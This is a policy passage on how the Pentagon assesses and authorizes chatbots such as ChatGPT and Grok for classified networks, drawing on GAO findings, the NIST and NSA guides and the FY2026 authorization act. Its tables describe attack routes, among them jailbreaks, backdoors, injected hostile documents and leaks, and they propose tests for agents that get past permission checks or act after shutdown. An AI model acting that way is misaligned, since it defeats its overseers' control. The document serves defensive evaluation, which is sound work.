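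After approval, staff scan for new flaws and review the controls at least once a year. The guide also asks them to watch for departures from the model's trained behaviour. It warns that an adversary might flood a system with junk to influence its answers or make monitoring too expensive. An authorizing official can decide not to monitor a system at all, but must document the reasons.

| Step | What it examines in the hosting | What it examines in the model's behaviour |
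|---|---|---|
| Rating the system | Information held and harm from its loss | Nothing directly, though the model's outputs can change the rating |
| Choosing controls | Accounts, encryption, logs, software integrity | Little |
| Cloud approval | Data centre, staff and connections | Nothing |
| Assessment | Whether the controls work | Whatever tests the team has put in the model's file |
| Authorization | Remaining security risk | Test results, as background |
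| Monitoring | New flaws and attacks | Departures from trained behaviour, if anyone has defined them |

The fourth step is therefore the main opportunity to catch sycophancy, a backdoor or a vulnerability to hidden instructions, and what it catches depends on which tests the team runs. In the Anthropic case, the California court gave weight to the Pentagon's practice of testing each new version before installing it. The guide sets no minimum for those tests and acknowledges that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer to what cybersecurity criteria is sufficient".

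### Rules and advice written for AI

The guide, dated 14 July 2025, is the Pentagon's most detailed public advice on putting AI through the framework. It matches threats such as poisoned data and stolen models to existing controls, and calls for a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components). It also recommends testing AI in realistic conditions against a simulated enemy. Military organizations can choose which parts of the guide to apply, except for the binding policies it cites. It leaves standards for a model's performance to a separate set of tools, the Responsible AI Toolkit.

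The Pentagon's chief information office (DoD CIO, now DoW CIO) published the guide and still listed it in its library in July 2026. The office has also announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct that relies more on automation, continuous monitoring and reusing assessments. It is unclear how much of the older framework this replaces. In August 2026 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, still listed Instruction 8510.01, which establishes the older framework, among the rules for its projects.

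The NSA and its partners have published two guides that are good starting points for a military review, though neither is compulsory. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) recommends that operators fully evaluate a model's accuracy, performance and security each time they change to a new version. *AI Data Security* (2025) covers how to track where data came from and detect changes to it.

NIST is developing control overlays for AI, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses. It proposed them in August 2025 for uses including chat assistants, single agents and groups of agents. NIST has also released a preliminary draft of a companion document, the Cyber AI Profile, for public comment. According to Mondaq, the profile suggests AI-specific priorities for organizations that use NIST's general cybersecurity framework. The overlays would be more useful than the profile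 to a military assessor because they use the same numbered controls as the existing procedure. They would become compulsory on a classified network only if the Pentagon or the committee behind CNSSI 1253 adopted them.

Congress went further in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025 and gave the Pentagon 180 days to produce a department-wide policy on AI security. Section 1512 requires the policy to address threats including prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering with models and supply-chain attacks. Section 1533 orders a team to develop, by June 2027, a common framework for assessing models. Because the law requires the section 1512 policy but not the 2025 guide, a reviewer should ask for the policy before relying on the guide. Congress passes a new authorization act every year, so the fiscal 2027 act may change these duties.

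| Rule or advice | Status | Bearing on a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction 8510.01 and CNSSI 1253 | Binding | Require an assessment but set no pass mark for a chatbot |
| Pentagon's AI guide, 2025 | Advice that cites binding rules | Describes the file each model needs |
| NSA guidance, 2024 and 2025 | Advice | Full evaluation of each new version; checks on data |
| NIST's overlays for AI | Proposed in August 2025 | Would adapt numbered controls to chatbots and agents |
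| Authorization act for fiscal 2026 | Law | Orders a policy on named attacks and a common assessment framework |

### The January memo and the wait for ChatGPT

Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026, by contrast, told the AI office to arrange deliveries so that the military could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. It listed testing and authorizations to operate among the possible obstacles to speed, and set up a team that could waive requirements not set by statute. Most of the Risk Management Framework is department policy, so the team could in principle waive parts of it, but it couldn't waive the duties in the authorization act.

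The memo also changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI, which now includes using models without supplier policies that may limit lawful military uses, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026). The memo emphasized "objectivity" as a criterion for buying models. A reviewer could test a model's objectivity by asking it the same question worded from opposite sides, which would also reveal sycophancy.

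ChatGPT launched on GenAI.mil 203 days after OpenAI announced that it would, far longer than the memo's 30 days. Edwards (2026) reports in *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July* that Mohammed Husain, OpenAI's strategic delivery lead for cyber, told a conference in mid-June that an announcement would come in early July. The launch missed that target by about eight weeks. The comparison with the 30 days is a little unfair, because introducing a new supplier takes more work than updating a model already in place.

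The Pentagon has not said publicly who tested the model during those months, which attacks they tried or what they found. Faults that testers found and OpenAI fixed might explain the eight-week delay, but so might paperwork or computing capacity. The department is also not known to have publicly answered Senator Warren's question about how it tests Grok.

Some testing also remained to be done after the launch. The Pentagon said it would add features to ChatGPT Mil over time, Vincent reports, and each could give an attacker something new to exploit. Grok came with automatic, fast and expert reasoning modes. Turning reasoning on roughly doubled an earlier Grok model's refusals, so testers should evaluate each mode separately.

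### What GAO found in October

GAO's October report is the best public evidence of how the Pentagon oversees AI in practice, though it covers all kinds of AI. By February 2026 the department had 378 AI projects, which GAO calls use cases. GAO surveyed ten organizations, including the military services and Cyber Command, about one project each. GAO acknowledges that ten projects are too few to represent the rest.

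Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Those teams had at least looked for risks. It is more worrying that three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after it entered service. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Most had taken at least first steps to apply them, and some projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo and are not binding rules.

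Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the full report, identifies two answers as especially relevant to classified chatbots. The Marine Corps said the department's responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A Marine Corps team might therefore have to test a model on an unclassified network, without the secret documents it will later read. The Air Force said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Its assessors may therefore struggle to record anything about a model beyond the supplier's own claims.

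The office that should help with such problems is small. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for the AI office's Responsible AI Division, but by February 2026 it had filled only three. Matthew Johnson, the chief of responsible AI, left that month. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest of the posts while the AI office was reorganizing. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April.

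The three staff members don't review every project, because each military organization reviews its own. But they are supposed to provide guidance for others. The council through which organizations share their experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four organizations told GAO that more cooperation could have eased problems they had during that gap.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October. In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had also urged federal agencies to collect lessons from buying AI and apply them to later purchases. If agencies did this for chatbots, the second command to admit a model could start its review with the faults the first command found.

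### Speed as a defence and as a danger

In his January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between what a model does and what people want from it. A rival military that accepts more mistakes may learn to use AI sooner and plan faster in a war.

A faster review can also improve security. New versions often resist attacks better, so a slow review can leave a network running a model whose flaws adversaries already know. Staff who can't get a good model at work may use an unreviewed one at home. An unnamed official told Vincent that the department wants to deploy tools "faster than our adversaries can adapt". Replacing a model often would spoil some attacks that an enemy had prepared, though attacks on one model often work on related ones.

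Officials' evidence for the benefits is weaker. Emil Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours, which a model could help draft in five, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. Saving 195 hours on each would save 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 130 full-time staff. But Michael's figures were an illustration, and they don't include the time needed to find errors in the draft. Many such reports are also unclassified, so the time saved on them is a reason to improve GenAI.mil rather than to hurry models onto SIPRNet.

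Critics reply that an untested model may not provide a military advantage. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Testing shows officers where a model is reliable. Without testing, they have to either check everything, which wastes the time the model saved, or trust the model where they shouldn't. The Pentagon's own 2022 strategy similarly argues that people adopt trustworthy AI faster because they hesitate less to use it.

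Critics can also point out that a mistake is hard to undo. The Pentagon took 220 days to remove Claude even though nothing had gone wrong with the model. In September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they were increasingly concerned that the department had put fast adoption ahead of effective governance.

Which side is right depends on the task. Suppose 30 more days of testing would cut the chance of a serious, exploited flaw from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The delay would be worthwhile if the harm from the flaw would outweigh 600 days of the model's benefits (30 ÷ 0.05). Officials should quickly admit a tool that fills in travel forms, because a flaw in it could hardly do that much harm, but they should take the extra 30 days to test a tool that ranks targets, because a flaw in it could do that much harm in an afternoon.

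The Pentagon could also shorten the wait without cutting tests. If suppliers gave its testers each version before public release, the testers could do part of the review before the 30 days began. They could also prepare their questions, hostile documents and scanners in advance, run the same set on every version, and add new attacks as they appear.

### A review for each route of attack

Existing rules largely let each team choose its tests. The table sets out a proposed complete review for a model on a classified network. Every stopping result is also a proposal. The last column shows which parts of the review current rules already require, at least in general terms, and which would be new.

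| Route of attack | Evidence to demand | Test | Result that should stop admission | Risk someone must sign for | Required today or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks practised on the public version | List of differences in weights, prompts and filters | Outside team develops attacks on the public version and replays them on the military copy | An attack gets the user data or actions that the account should not allow | Attacks nobody has found; delay before repairs arrive | Security testing required; replay proposed |
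| Poisoned training data and backdoors | Training records; access to the weights | Two kinds of scanner, also tried on spare copies with planted backdoors | An unexplained trigger, or scanners that miss most planted ones | A trigger unlike those the scanners can find | Checks on origin and integrity required; backdoor scans proposed |
| Hostile documents | List of every source the model reads; injection results for each use | Attackers revise planted instructions and false claims over hundreds of tries | An irreversible action, or a suppressed warning that the display doesn't reveal | Lies that no software can check | Proposed |
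| Leaks between clearance levels | Design of labels and permissions | Automated searches from accounts in different compartments, including recently closed ones | One forbidden passage reaches the model's input | Wrong labels; secrets inferred from harmless records | Access controls required; retrieval tests proposed |
| A spy with a valid login | Sample logs showing each passage retrieved | A tester secretly assembles a file on one subject | Investigators can't trace the file to the tester | A patient spy who asks only about his own work | Logs required; exercise proposed |
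| Wrong or flattering answers | Error rates on military questions, for each mode | Questions with known answers, asked with opposite hints and with and without a deadline | Errors or changed answers above a limit the commander set beforehand | Mistakes on subjects the adversary knows better | Performance testing called for in the guide; these tests proposed |
| An agent that exceeds its task | Full list of its permissions and keys | Blocked tasks, hijacking attempts and a timed shutdown | It gets past a permission check or acts after shutdown | Flaws in the software that enforces permissions | Account controls required; agent drills proposed |
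| Tampering by the supplier or its staff | Names of all who can give commands; signed hashes | Recompute hashes of weights, prompts and filters on arrival and in use | A mismatch, or an administrator whom nobody competent supervises | Changes made before signing | Integrity and supply-chain checks required; hashing prompts proposed |
| Loss of the model | An approved substitute and a plan for working without either | Switch the model off for a day | An essential task stops | Failure of a cloud or contractor that both models share | Contingency plans required; substitute model proposed |

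The number of trials should depend on how many failures the command can tolerate. Suppose a chatbot runs 1,000 searches a day and the command will accept at most one leaked passage a month, or about 1 in 30,000 searches. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 90,000 searches without a leak to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chatbot meets that limit. Ordinary software could run these searches, because it only has to compare each passage's label with the account's permissions.

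Tests that need an expert's judgement will be smaller. Analysts might manage to write and grade 300 questions about foreign navies. Even if the model made up nothing in its answers, the test would show only that it does so less than about 1 per cent of the time. The analysts should keep the questions secret from the supplier, or later versions of the model may do well because developers trained them on the answers.

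A model could pass every test and still have a flaw that an adversary finds, so it matters who signs to accept the remaining risk. The authorizing official can judge leaks, logs and tampering, but the commander who will act on the model's answers should sign for the risk that they are wrong or flattering. If the commander won't sign for using the model to choose targets, the operator could still admit it for translation or for summarizing unimportant documents.

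Some suppliers may refuse to provide the evidence, especially access to the weights. The Pentagon could let its testers run scans on the supplier's premises, or have the supplier run them on copies in which the testers have secretly planted backdoors. If the supplier refuses both, the official would be accepting the full risk of a backdoor based only on the supplier's assurances. This applies to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, but xAI's history of unreviewed changes makes its assurances less credible unless it proves that it has fixed its procedures.

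### When the review has to start again

Under the 2025 guide, adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization". Staff must still assess the new model, and a new authorization should follow if the authorizing official decides that the system's risk has changed. With a language model, the official can't know whether the risk has changed until someone has tested the new version, so this approach is better suited to minor changes in software that behaves predictably.

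| Change | Tests to repeat | Rule today |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including minor versions | All tests of behaviour, plus backdoor scans and hashes | New assessment required; full retest only advised |
| New system prompt, filter or reasoning mode | Jailbreaks, hostile documents, wrong answers | Staff must control changes to the system; behaviour tests proposed |
| New tool or wider permissions | Agent tests and hostile documents | Official decides whether the risk has changed; automatic retest proposed |
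| New data source or group of users | Leaks and hostile documents | Guide recommends checking whether the system needs a new rating |
| Another command or network adopts the model | Everything that depends on users, documents or tools | Official must review the earlier evidence; repeat tests proposed |
| New cloud company, contractor or administrator | Tampering and loss of service | Supply-chain review required; its depth varies |
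| A new attack on the public version | That attack and several reworded forms of it | Known software flaws need patches; replay proposed |

To avoid repeated work, the Pentagon encourages its organizations to accept one another's approvals, a practice called reciprocity. A second command can reasonably reuse the first command's scan if the model's weights are identical. But if the first command's chatbot read only American manuals and the second's will read captured files, the second command shouldn't reuse the first's test of how the model handles hostile documents.

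If an attack on the public version becomes known during a crisis, the operator may have to install a repair within a day, which leaves no time for a full review. A short set of tests could first cover the repaired flaw, leaks and irreversible actions, while the previous version stays ready in case the new one fails. The official could then approve the repair for a fixed period, such as 14 days, and withdraw it if the remaining tests have not finished by then.
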